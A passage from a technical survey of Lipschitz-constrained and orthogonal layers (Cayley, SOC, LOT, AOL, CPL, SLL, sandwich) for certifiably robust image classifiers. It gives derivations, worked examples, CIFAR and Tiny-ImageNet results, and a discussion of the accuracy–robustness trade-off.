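Both columns of Q have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and they are perpendicular because 0.6 · (−0.8) + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0. Q rotates every vector by 53.1 degrees, the angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8.

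The angle is 2·arctan(a) when a replaces 0.5. Setting a = 1 gives a quarter turn, but no finite a gives a half turn. In any dimension, the transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out half turns and reflections. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) says the transform covers every orthogonal matrix with determinant +1, but the half turn in two dimensions is a counterexample.

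For a convolution, the method pads the kernel to the size of the image, takes the Fourier transform of both, applies the Cayley formula at each frequency and transforms the result back. Trockman and Kolter proved that the output is always real, although the intermediate matrices are complex. In 32-bit arithmetic, their layers changed a signal's norm by at most 0.001%.

The main computational burden is inverting one matrix per frequency in every training step. For n-by-n images, the computation grows as n²c³. The inverse also usually spreads the kernel over the whole image. In the example with 64 channels, W then contains about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 36,864 for a 3-by-3 kernel. A program can store W as frequency matrices, but it still has to transform every image to the frequency domain and back at test time. The layer also cannot skip positions, so Trockman and Kolter moved neighbouring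 pixels into separate channels, as Li and colleagues had done for BCOP.

Averaged over five CIFAR-10 runs with the large network of Li and colleagues, the Cayley layer reached 75.33% accuracy on unaltered images and 59.16% certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 75.11% and 58.29% for BCOP. BCOP's accuracy on unaltered images was about three points lower in its original paper, so the new training recipe improved that accuracy much more than the new layer did.

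Orthogonality also made only a modest difference. Reshaped kernel orthogonalization, which gives a 1-Lipschitz but not an orthogonal convolution, reached 74.47% accuracy and 57.50% CRA. When Trockman and Kolter scaled the Cayley network to a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.85, its CRA rose to 59.99% and its accuracy fell to 74.35%. They were surprised that the four best methods performed so similarly after such scaling, and suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality, which might help only in deeper networks.

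They also tested normalizing the images, as is common, which raised the bound on the Lipschitz constant to about 4.1. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 79.87% and CRA fell to 38.67%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 65.13% to 62.02%. As with a low temperature, the certificates became much looser while the network became only slightly easier to fool.

Their most accurate network, a wide residual network without a certificate, had 82.99% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.16% under AutoAttack at radius 36/255. An adversarially trained network they cited for comparison had 91.08% and 72.91%, the latter at radius 0.5, about 3.5 times as large. That network had a different architecture and additional unlabelled training images, but the gap is so large that these results don't suggest orthogonal layers alone could match adversarial training against attacks.

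### Skew orthogonal convolutions

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is also orthogonal:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

If A is a skew-symmetric matrix, exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the Taylor series of the exponential to build an orthogonal convolution, SOC, without a Fourier transform.

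They start from a free kernel M, flip it in both directions, swap its input and output channels, and subtract the result from M. For a single channel in one dimension, M = (1, 2, 5) becomes (1, 2, 5) − (5, 2, 1) = (−4, 0, 4). Convolution with the new kernel L corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix J, and they proved that every skew-symmetric convolution with an odd-sized kernel arises in this way. The layer then computes

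x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2! + …

where ⋆ stands for convolution. Each term needs one more convolution than the one before.

Singla and Feizi proved that stopping the series after k terms leaves an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of J. They rescaled each 3-by-3 kernel to keep this norm below 2.1, and the largest value they measured after training was 1.8. At that value, the error is at most 0.047 with the six terms used in training and 0.0000024 with the twelve used for evaluation. Across 40 layers, the twelve-term error raises the bound on the Lipschitz constant by about 0.01%.

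The exponential can produce half turns but not reflections, because its determinant is always +1. SOC can also pad images with zeros. Li and colleagues had proved that a single zero-padded convolution with a kernel larger than 1 cannot be orthogonal, but this result does not apply to SOC, which is a sequence of convolutions with new padding before each one.

Applying eleven convolutions in sequence in each layer makes SOC slow at test time. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) proposes a faster gradient computation for training but still names the repeated convolutions as a drawback. Boissin and colleagues show that block convolution can add up the series once and produce a kernel that can be stored, although Brau and colleagues say it cannot be. Boissin and colleagues found little gain in practice, because standard routines are fast for small kernels. Twelve terms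 of a 3-by-3 kernel produce a 23-by-23 kernel, which has 529 entries per pair of channels, while eleven small convolutions use 99. With zero padding, the single large convolution also gives different results near the edges.

Singla and Feizi compared SOC with BCOP in networks of different depths. At 20 layers, SOC took less than half as long to train. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255, both in per cent.

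| Convolutional layers | BCOP | SOC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.35 / 58.01 | 75.78 / 59.16 |
| 10 | 74.47 / 58.48 | 76.48 / 60.82 |
| 20 | 69.84 / 52.10 | 76.43 / 61.92 |
| 40 | 60.17 / 38.87 | 71.63 / 54.36 |

SOC's lead is small in shallow networks and grows to more than 15 points of CRA at 40 layers. This may be because the first two terms of the series, x + L⋆x, have the form of a residual connection, which usually makes deep networks easier to train. Gradient attenuation is an unlikely reason, because BCOP also preserves the gradient.

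Singla and Feizi also put SOC into standard residual networks, without certificates. A 50-layer network reached 94.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.47% for ordinary convolutions, so orthogonal convolutions do not by themselves prevent high accuracy. SOC did not make adversarial training more effective: under PGD attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 levels, an adversarially trained 18-layer network had 43.73% accuracy with SOC and 44.39% with ordinary convolutions.

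### LOT and the inverse square root

With both the Cayley transform and the exponential, a small free parameter gives a weight close to the identity. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, argued that this biases SOC, which deliberately keeps its kernels small so that the series converges quickly. Their layer uses

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V,

which leaves the directions of V unchanged and sets all its singular values to 1. Multiplying V by a positive constant has no effect on W. If V is already orthogonal, W equals V, so the formula can represent every orthogonal matrix, including half turns and reflections. Training may still not reach them all. A continuous path from a rotation to a reflection has to pass through a matrix with a singular value of zero, where the formula is undefined.

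LOT applies the formula at each frequency and computes the inverse square root by Newton's iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It starts from Y = VVᵀ (with the conjugate transpose for complex matrices) and Z = I, and repeats

Y ← ½·Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½·(3I − ZY)Z,

where both updates use the old values. Z approaches the inverse square root if V is small enough at the start, which rescaling can ensure. At each step, the product ZV is the same matrix that the Björck–Bowie iteration would produce from V. What sets LOT apart from reshaped kernel orthogonalization is therefore that it applies the iteration at each frequency instead of to the reshaped kernel.

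Xu and colleagues name the time and memory needed to run ten iterations in every training step as the main limitation. After training, they compute W once and store it, so only the Fourier transforms remain as extra work. They do this computation in 64-bit precision because the iteration can become unstable in 32 bits. They also add a border of zeros before the transform and cut it off afterwards, which improves robustness. Cutting can remove part of the signal, so the layer no longer preserves length exactly, though it stays 1-Lipschitz.

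LOT was hard to train in deep networks, so Xu and colleagues started most layers at the identity and replaced the output f(x) with the average of x and f(x), although averaging can shrink the gradient. Averaging seems to account for most of LOT's advantage over SOC. With 20 layers, LOT without averaging had 77.16% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a CRA of 62.14% at 36/255, compared with 76.90% and 61.87% for SOC. Averaging raised LOT's figures to 77.86% and 63.54% but did not help SOC.

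The main LOT results use a loss term that rewards larger margins and an activation that generalises MaxMin, both from earlier work on SOC. With these additions, the 20-layer LOT network reached 77.12% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.30% certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 36/255. At 40 layers, LOT's CRA was 63.50%, compared with 59.04% for SOC.

Xu and colleagues also labelled 500,000 extra images with a trained network and added them to the training set. LOT's CRA at 108/255 rose from 36.34% to 42.39%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.86%. SOC improved almost as much, from 36.04% to 42.01%, so the gain came from the extra data.

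### AOL and diagonal rescaling

Prach and Lampert gave up exact orthogonality to avoid inverses, series and Fourier transforms. Their almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, AOL, multiplies each column of a free matrix P by one number:

W = PD, with D_ii = ( Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij )^(−1/2).

The entry of PᵀP in row i and column j is the inner product of columns i and j of P, so a column shrinks more if it overlaps with others. If column i is zero, D_ii is set to zero.

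The proof that W has spectral norm at most 1 takes a few lines. Let v be a vector of length 1, w = Dv and M = PᵀP. Then

‖PDv‖² = wᵀMw ≤ Σ_ij |M_ij|·|w_i|·|w_j| ≤ Σ_i ( Σ_j |M_ij| )·w_i² ≤ Σ_i v_i² = 1.

The second inequality bounds each product |w_i|·|w_j| by (w_i² + w_j²)/2. The third holds because D_ii² cancels the sum in brackets. Araujo and colleagues later derived the same rescaling from a more general matrix inequality.

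Suppose P has the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6. Each row of PᵀP sums to 1.6, so D multiplies both columns by 0.79. The singular values of P are 1.26 and 0.63. Those of W are 1 and 0.5, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz but halves signals in one direction. If the columns of P were perpendicular, both singular values of W would be 1.

Overlapping columns reduce the range of scores the network can produce, which makes large margins harder to reach. Training therefore favours nearly orthogonal columns without an explicit penalty. Prach and Lampert found that, in trained layers, most inner products between different columns were very close to zero, although a few were clearly not.

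For a convolution, AOL computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation this takes depends on the size of the kernel, not the image, and the Lipschitz bound holds for both zero and wrap-around padding. Multiplying the factors into the kernel after training leaves an ordinary convolution with a kernel of the same size, so the finished layer needs no extra computation.

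The next table gives each method's CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The second SOC row and the LOT row come from Xu and colleagues and include the additional loss term and activation.

| Network | Unaltered | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, large network | 75.3 | 59.2 | not given | not given |
| SOC, 20 layers | 76.4 | 61.9 | not given | not given |
| SOC with additions, 20 layers | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
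| LOT with additions, 20 layers | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL, largest network | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |

AOL's accuracy on unaltered images was 5.5 points lower than LOT's, but its CRA at 108/255 was 12.7 points higher. AOL also certified 23.7% of images at a radius of 1, which earlier papers had not reported. The trade-off came largely from the loss function, as in the earlier comparison with SOC. With the offset and temperature divided by four, AOL's small network about matched LOT's accuracy on unaltered images and had a slightly lower CRA than LOT at all three radii. Even so, AOL's largest network had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images as LOT with 500,000 extra images, and its CRA at 108/255 was more than six points higher.

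## Araujo et al. and the common algebra of 1-Lipschitz layers, 2022–2023

AOL and the orthogonal layers constrain a linear map and apply the activation separately. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) introduced a 1-Lipschitz layer that contains its own activation and subtracts the result from its input, whereas a residual network adds it. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) presented a single matrix inequality that covers this layer, AOL, spectral normalization and orthogonal layers, and derived a new layer from it.

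### Convex potential layers

The convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wσ(Wᵀx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and σ is ReLU. Meunier and colleagues arrived at it by treating a residual network as an approximation of a flow, in which points move continuously with a velocity that depends on their position. Each layer is one step of this movement. If the velocity is −∇f(x) for a convex function f, every point moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface, and the squared distance between two points x and z changes at the rate

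−2 · (x − z)ᵀ(∇f(x) − ∇f(z)).

Convexity makes the product non-negative, so the points never move apart.

A layer takes a finite step, x − η∇f(x), which can overshoot. For f(x) = 3x² in one dimension, the gradient is 6x and the step gives (1 − 6η)x, which is 1-Lipschitz only if η is at most 1/3. In general, the limit is 2/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of ∇f. For CPL, f is a sum of convex functions, one for each column of W, and its gradient, Wσ(Wᵀx + b), has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖². The layer therefore uses a step size of 2/‖W‖².

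The velocity can also include a term Ax with a skew-symmetric A, which rotates points without changing the distances between them. Meunier and colleagues showed that solving this part exactly gives the matrix exponential used in SOC, and that a standard approximation, the midpoint rule, gives the Cayley transform.

With one input, a weight of −1 and no bias, CPL computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Anil and colleagues had shown that no plain stack of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 can represent this function. A CPL layer with a single neuron leaves its input unchanged when the neuron is inactive and reflects it when the neuron is active, so it preserves the gradient norm. With several neurons, the layer can still shrink the gradient. When all of them are active, it multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², which is zero at s ≈ 0.71·‖W‖.

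Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks of up to 1,000 layers without batch normalization, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy. They used one power iteration per training step and 100 before certification. On CIFAR-10, their smallest network beat a 10-layer SOC network by more than ten points in accuracy under ten steps of PGD at radius 0.8, but by only 2.7 points in certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 108/255. They suggested that CPL's true Lipschitz constant is below the bound of 1, which would make its certificates too cautious. Ten steps of PGD is also a weak attack, so some of the difference may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed.

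### One inequality for linear and residual layers

Araujo and colleagues start from any weight matrix W and look for a diagonal matrix T with positive entries such that

WᵀW ⪯ T.

The symbol ⪯ means that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue or, equivalently, that ‖Wv‖² ≤ vᵀTv for every vector v. If the condition holds, both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

g(x) = WT^(−1/2)x + b,

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

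For the linear layer g, let Δ be the difference between two inputs and set v = T^(−1/2)Δ. Then

‖WT^(−1/2)Δ‖² = ‖Wv‖² ≤ vᵀTv = ‖Δ‖².

For the residual layer h, let u = WᵀΔ be the change in the values that enter the activation, and s the change in the values that leave it. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so each s_i equals u_i times some number between 0 and 1. Hence s_i·(u_i − s_i) ≥ 0. The output changes by Δ − 2WT⁻¹s, and expanding the square gives

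‖Δ − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 4ΔᵀWT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹s.

In the middle term, ΔᵀW is uᵀ. In the last term, the condition allows T in place of WᵀW, which leaves 4sᵀT⁻¹s. Therefore

‖Δ − 2WT⁻¹s‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4 Σ_i s_i(u_i − s_i)/T_ii ≤ ‖Δ‖².

The same proof works for the sigmoid and tanh, whose slopes also stay between 0 and 1. It fails for MaxMin, which exchanges values between neurons. With W = T = I and no bias, MaxMin turns (−1, 1) into (1, −1), so the residual layer outputs (−3, 3). The layer maps the origin to itself, so it triples the distance between the origin and (−1, 1). MaxMin still works after the linear layer g, where the activation only has to be 1-Lipschitz.

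Each choice of T gives a pair of layers:

| T | Linear layer g | Residual layer h |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²·I | Spectral normalization | CPL |
| I, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Row sums of the absolute values of WᵀW | AOL | Residual version of AOL |

T sets a separate step size for each neuron in the residual layer. Suppose W has two perpendicular columns of lengths 1 and 10. CPL uses T = diag(100, 100), which gives the short column's neuron a hundredth of the effect it could have while keeping the layer 1-Lipschitz. The AOL choice, T = diag(1, 100), gives both neurons the full effect allowed.

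### Diagonal dominance and SLL

The AOL choice follows from the Gershgorin circle theorem. One consequence of this theorem is that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is diagonally dominant. For T − WᵀW, this requires

T_ii ≥ Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij,

and AOL takes the smallest permitted values. Araujo and colleagues proved that, of all T that make T − WᵀW diagonally dominant, this one brings WT^(−1/2) closest to an orthogonal matrix. It helps explain why Prach and Lampert found nearly orthogonal weights after training.

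Diagonal dominance is sufficient but not necessary, so other values of T may work better. To reach some of them, Araujo and colleagues gave each neuron a positive number q_i, divided row i of T − WᵀW by q_i and multiplied column j by q_j. This leaves the eigenvalues and the diagonal unchanged but multiplies each off-diagonal entry by q_j/q_i. Requiring diagonal dominance of the rescaled matrix gives

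T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j/q_i.

The residual layer with this T is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, which is optimisation where a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. SLL computes T with a formula because searching for the best T with a numerical solver would be impractical for large networks. Training adjusts q together with W. Raising q_i enlarges neuron i's step and shrinks the steps of neurons whose columns overlap with its own. The paper's result tables include no version with all q_i equal, so the benefit of learning them is unclear.

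As an example, let W have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). WᵀW then has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), and its eigenvalues are 1.6404 and 0.6096. With q = (1, 2), the SLL formula gives

T₁₁ = 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, T₂₂ = 0.5/2 + 1.25 = 1.5.

| Choice | T | Rows of T − WᵀW | Its eigenvalues | Singular values of WT^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | diag(1.6404, 1.6404) | (0.6404, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.3904) | 0 and 1.03 | 1 and 0.610 |
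| AOL | diag(1.5, 1.75) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0.617 |
| SLL | diag(2, 1.5) | (1, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.25) | 0 and 1.25 | 1 and 0.577 |

No eigenvalue is negative, so all three choices satisfy the condition. In each case one eigenvalue is exactly zero, so even rounding 1.6404 down to 1.64 would break the inequality. In this example, the spectral choice is also a special case of SLL, with q = (1, 1.28).

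With T = diag(2, 1.5) and no bias, the residual layer processes the input (1, 1) as follows:

- Wᵀx = (1, 1.5), which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- Multiplying by T⁻¹ gives (0.5, 1), and multiplying by W gives (1, 1).
- Subtracting twice this from the input gives (−1, −1).

The input (1, 0) becomes (−0.33, −0.67), so its length falls from 1 to 0.75.

### SLL's results and their correction

The first published SLL results were too high. To avoid division by zero, the program computed q_j/(q_i + 10⁻⁶) instead of q_j/q_i, which makes T slightly too small, or much too small when some q_i is itself tiny. For a single neuron with a weight of length 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, T is 0.5 instead of 1, and the layer's slope is −3 when the neuron is active. Kai Hu, who worked on later Lipschitz networks, reported the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected figures for the two CIFAR datasets.

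The table gives CRA and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, both in per cent. The Cayley figures come from a retrained network that is wider than the one described earlier. The corrected SLL networks use the old formula in training and the exact one for certification.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | not given |
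| SOC with additions, 20 layers | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | not given |
| CPL, X-Large | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | not given |
| AOL, largest | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| SLL, Small, corrected | 41M | 71.3 | 62.7 | 53.8 | 45.4 | 20.4 |
| SLL, X-Large, first published | 236M | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL, X-Large, corrected | 236M | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 21.5 |

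The abstract still claims that SLL outperforms previous approaches on certified accuracy. After the correction, on CIFAR-10, this holds only at a radius of 36/255, and by a fraction of a point. AOL is better at every larger radius, with just over half the parameters.

The comparison with CPL does not isolate the effect of the layer either. The two X-Large networks have the same dimensions, but SLL trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200 and used Prach and Lampert's loss with an offset of 2.12. That loss alone would be expected to produce SLL's lower accuracy on unaltered images and higher CRA at 108/255. The offset also affects the comparison with AOL. With AOL's offset of √2, the uncorrected X-Large SLL network had a CRA of 46.1% at 108/255, already below AOL's 49.0%.

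SLL did better on CIFAR-100. At 36/255, its corrected X-Large network had a CRA of 36.5%, compared with 33.7% for AOL and 33.4% for CPL. At 108/255, it had 21.8%, compared with 20.7% for AOL and 12.6% for CPL. SLL also trains quickly because its formula needs no power iteration or matrix inverse. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds for the X-Large network, compared with 163 for CPL. The Small network took 20 seconds, compared with 30 for the Cayley network, even though the Cayley network has half as many parameters.

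Under AutoAttack, the X-Large network kept 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, 60.2% at 108/255 and 39.4% at 1. On CIFAR-100, it kept 42.7%, 33.2% and 19.5% at the same radii. These figures are upper bounds on the robust accuracy of the networks that Araujo and colleagues attacked, but those networks contained the error, so the figures are not exactly comparable with the corrected certificates.

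The error also affects the certificates for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Araujo and colleagues did not recompute these certificates. The X-Large network for this dataset had 1.1 billion parameters, 32.1% accuracy on unaltered images and a reported CRA of 23.2% at 36/255 and 12.0% at 108/255. The corresponding figures for an earlier method, which bounds the Lipschitz constant locally around each image, were 36.9%, 23.4% and 6.1%. That method took 41 minutes to process the validation images on four graphics processors, compared with eight seconds for SLL.

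### The sandwich layer

Spectral normalization, orthogonal layers and AOL bound each weight matrix separately, without accounting for how one layer's weights interact with the next. For example, the earlier ReLU network for |x| has two matrices, each with spectral norm √2. Scaling each to norm 1 halves the network's output, even though its Lipschitz constant is already 1.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which computes a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of a whole trained network. It multiplies each neuron's inequality s_i(u_i − s_i) ≥ 0 by a positive weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest bound. In the proof for the residual layer, 1/T_ii has the same role as these weights. LipSDP's search is feasible only for fairly small networks. Training under its constraint was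 harder still and became very slow at around 1,000 neurons.

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, found a formula that satisfies the LipSDP constraint automatically. Their sandwich layer computes

h(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The optimiser adjusts a vector d and two matrices X and Y without any restriction. The program sets Ψ = diag(e^d) and obtains A and B from an extended Cayley transform:

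Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

The slope inequality again shows that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Let Δ be the change in the input, s the change after the activation, and p = Ψs. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the output is 2‖p‖² − 2‖Bᵀp‖². The slope inequality gives ‖p‖² ≤ √2·Δᵀ(Bᵀp), so the squared change is at most

2√2·Δᵀ(Bᵀp) − 2‖Bᵀp‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2·Bᵀp‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖².

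The layer represents |x| when B is the column (0.71, −0.71), both rows of A are (0.71, 0), and Ψ = I. The matrix √2·B turns x into (x, −x), ReLU keeps the positive part of each entry, and √2·Aᵀ adds them to give (|x|, 0). Both matrices still have spectral norm √2, but neither has to be scaled down because the constraint applies to them jointly.

A stack of sandwich layers is an ordinary feedforward network, because Aᵀ from one layer and B from the next combine into a single weight matrix. Wang and Manchester proved that such stacks, with suitable scaling at both ends, can represent every feedforward network that meets the LipSDP condition for a given bound, and no others. AOL and orthogonal layers with ReLU can represent only some of these networks. SLL is a residual layer and lies outside this class. Some 1-Lipschitz feedforward networks also lie outside it, because LipSDP's bound can exceed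 the true constant. The result also requires activations with slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes MaxMin.

Wang and Manchester tested how tight the bounds were by fitting networks to a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, so the best fit needs the steepest slope the constraint allows. The table gives the largest slope that a search found, as a percentage of the permitted maximum. All the networks had about 130,000 parameters.

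| Lipschitz bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

For the sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9. Part of the excess over 1 may be harmless rescaling, because Ψ can enlarge the weights of a ReLU network without changing its output.

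### Sandwich layers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The next table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. For each dataset, Wang and Manchester tried several Lipschitz bounds and kept the one with the best accuracy at 36/255. That bound was 2 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for Tiny-ImageNet. They also normalized the images, which raises the network's overall bound further.

| Dataset and layer | Parameters | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
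|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AOL | 48M | 31.6 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonal | 48M | 52.2 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 118M | 54.8 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 3M | 54.2 | 44.3 | 35.5 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 48M | 57.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, orthogonal | 43M | 30.9 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL | 314M | 30.3 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
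| Tiny-ImageNet, sandwich | 37M | 35.0 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 21.4 |

The sandwich network with 3 million parameters roughly matched an SLL network almost 40 times its size. Its advantage over AOL and orthogonal layers is harder to interpret, because Wang and Manchester name ReLU as their default activation, while earlier work had paired those layers with MaxMin because ReLU shrinks the gradient. The AOL network's 31.6% accuracy on unaltered images is also 12 points below the CIFAR-100 figure Araujo and colleagues list for the largest AOL network.

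In a separate test of certified accuracy, Wang and Manchester left the images unnormalized, limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 and used the same loss parameters as SLL. The CIFAR-100 figures for SLL in this table have been corrected, but the Tiny-ImageNet figures for SLL still contain the error.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
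| CIFAR-100, SLL, Small | 41M | 45.8 | 34.7 | 26.5 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SLL, X-Large | 236M | 47.6 | 36.5 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL, X-Large | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network's certificates are about as good as the Small SLL network's, and the X-Large SLL network's are better than both. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network leads at every radius with less than 4% as many parameters. Correcting SLL's results would probably widen this lead, since the same error inflated most of SLL's CIFAR certificates.

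Sandwich convolutions apply the Cayley transform at each frequency, so they share the practical drawbacks of the Cayley layer. On CIFAR-100, the largest sandwich network took 78 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 55 seconds for an orthogonal network of the same size.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) later compared these layers in 121 paired tests of certified accuracy at radius 1. The sandwich layer beat SLL in 90 tests and lost in 25, while SLL beat AOL in 104. SLL and orthogonal layers did not differ significantly. AOL ranked above SLL in the corrected CIFAR-10 results at that radius, so their ranking seems to depend on the data and training setup as well as the layer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since reported better certified accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet with a network that uses no convolutions.

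## Whether a small Lipschitz constant costs accuracy, 2018–2025

The certified CIFAR-10 networks in the SLL comparison correctly classify 71% to 79% of unaltered images, while ordinary networks reach about 95%. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether the Lipschitz constraint itself causes this gap.

Accuracy may be lost because the function class is too small, so that no network in it is accurate and also keeps its decision boundary far from most images. Or such a network may exist, but optimization may fail to find it. The training set may also be too small, so that the network fits the training images but fails on new ones. More pessimistically, there may be no classifier of any kind that is both accurate and robust on this data.

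### Functions that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, studied plain ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' norms is at most k. They used the ℓ∞ norm, for which the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The two matrices of the ReLU network for |x| have norms 1 and 2, so the product of the norms is 2, although |x| has Lipschitz constant 1.

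To show that no other weights do better, they followed a network's output along a straight line through the input space. They defined its intrinsic variability as the total change in slope along the line plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, which gives 4. A ReLU cannot increase this quantity, and a linear layer can multiply it by at most the layer's norm. No network in the class can therefore exceed 2k, the variability of a straight line of slope k. So |x| needs k = 2, a zigzag with nine corners and slopes of 1 and −1 needs k = 10, and no finite k is enough for an endless sine wave.

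The limit shrinks a classifier's certified radii but does not necessarily lower its accuracy. A network with k = 1 cannot represent |x| − 1, but it can represent (|x| − 1)/2, which has the same sign everywhere and so classifies every point the same way. The scores and certified radii are then half as large. For the zigzag, they shrink to a tenth or less, so training has to balance a complicated boundary against large certified radii.

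Huster and colleagues saw a similar conflict on MNIST. They trained a network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product of its weight matrices' norms. Raising the penalty widened the certified region at first, but further increases only lowered accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting.

The result covers less than the paper's title suggests. When Huster and colleagues used a bound that treats the two layers jointly, it gave the network for |x| its true constant of 1, and trained networks learned functions with a variability above 2k. Their argument for extending the limit to ℓ2 assumes that the spectral norm never exceeds the ∞-norm, which is false for a column of two ones, whose ∞-norm is 1 and spectral norm is 1.41. A later theorem by Anil and colleagues does rule out |x| for plain ReLU stacks in ℓ2, and their GroupSort networks avoid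 the problem in both norms.

### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes an argument that applies to every classifier. In its example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

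With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' means from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes.

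Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered data has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

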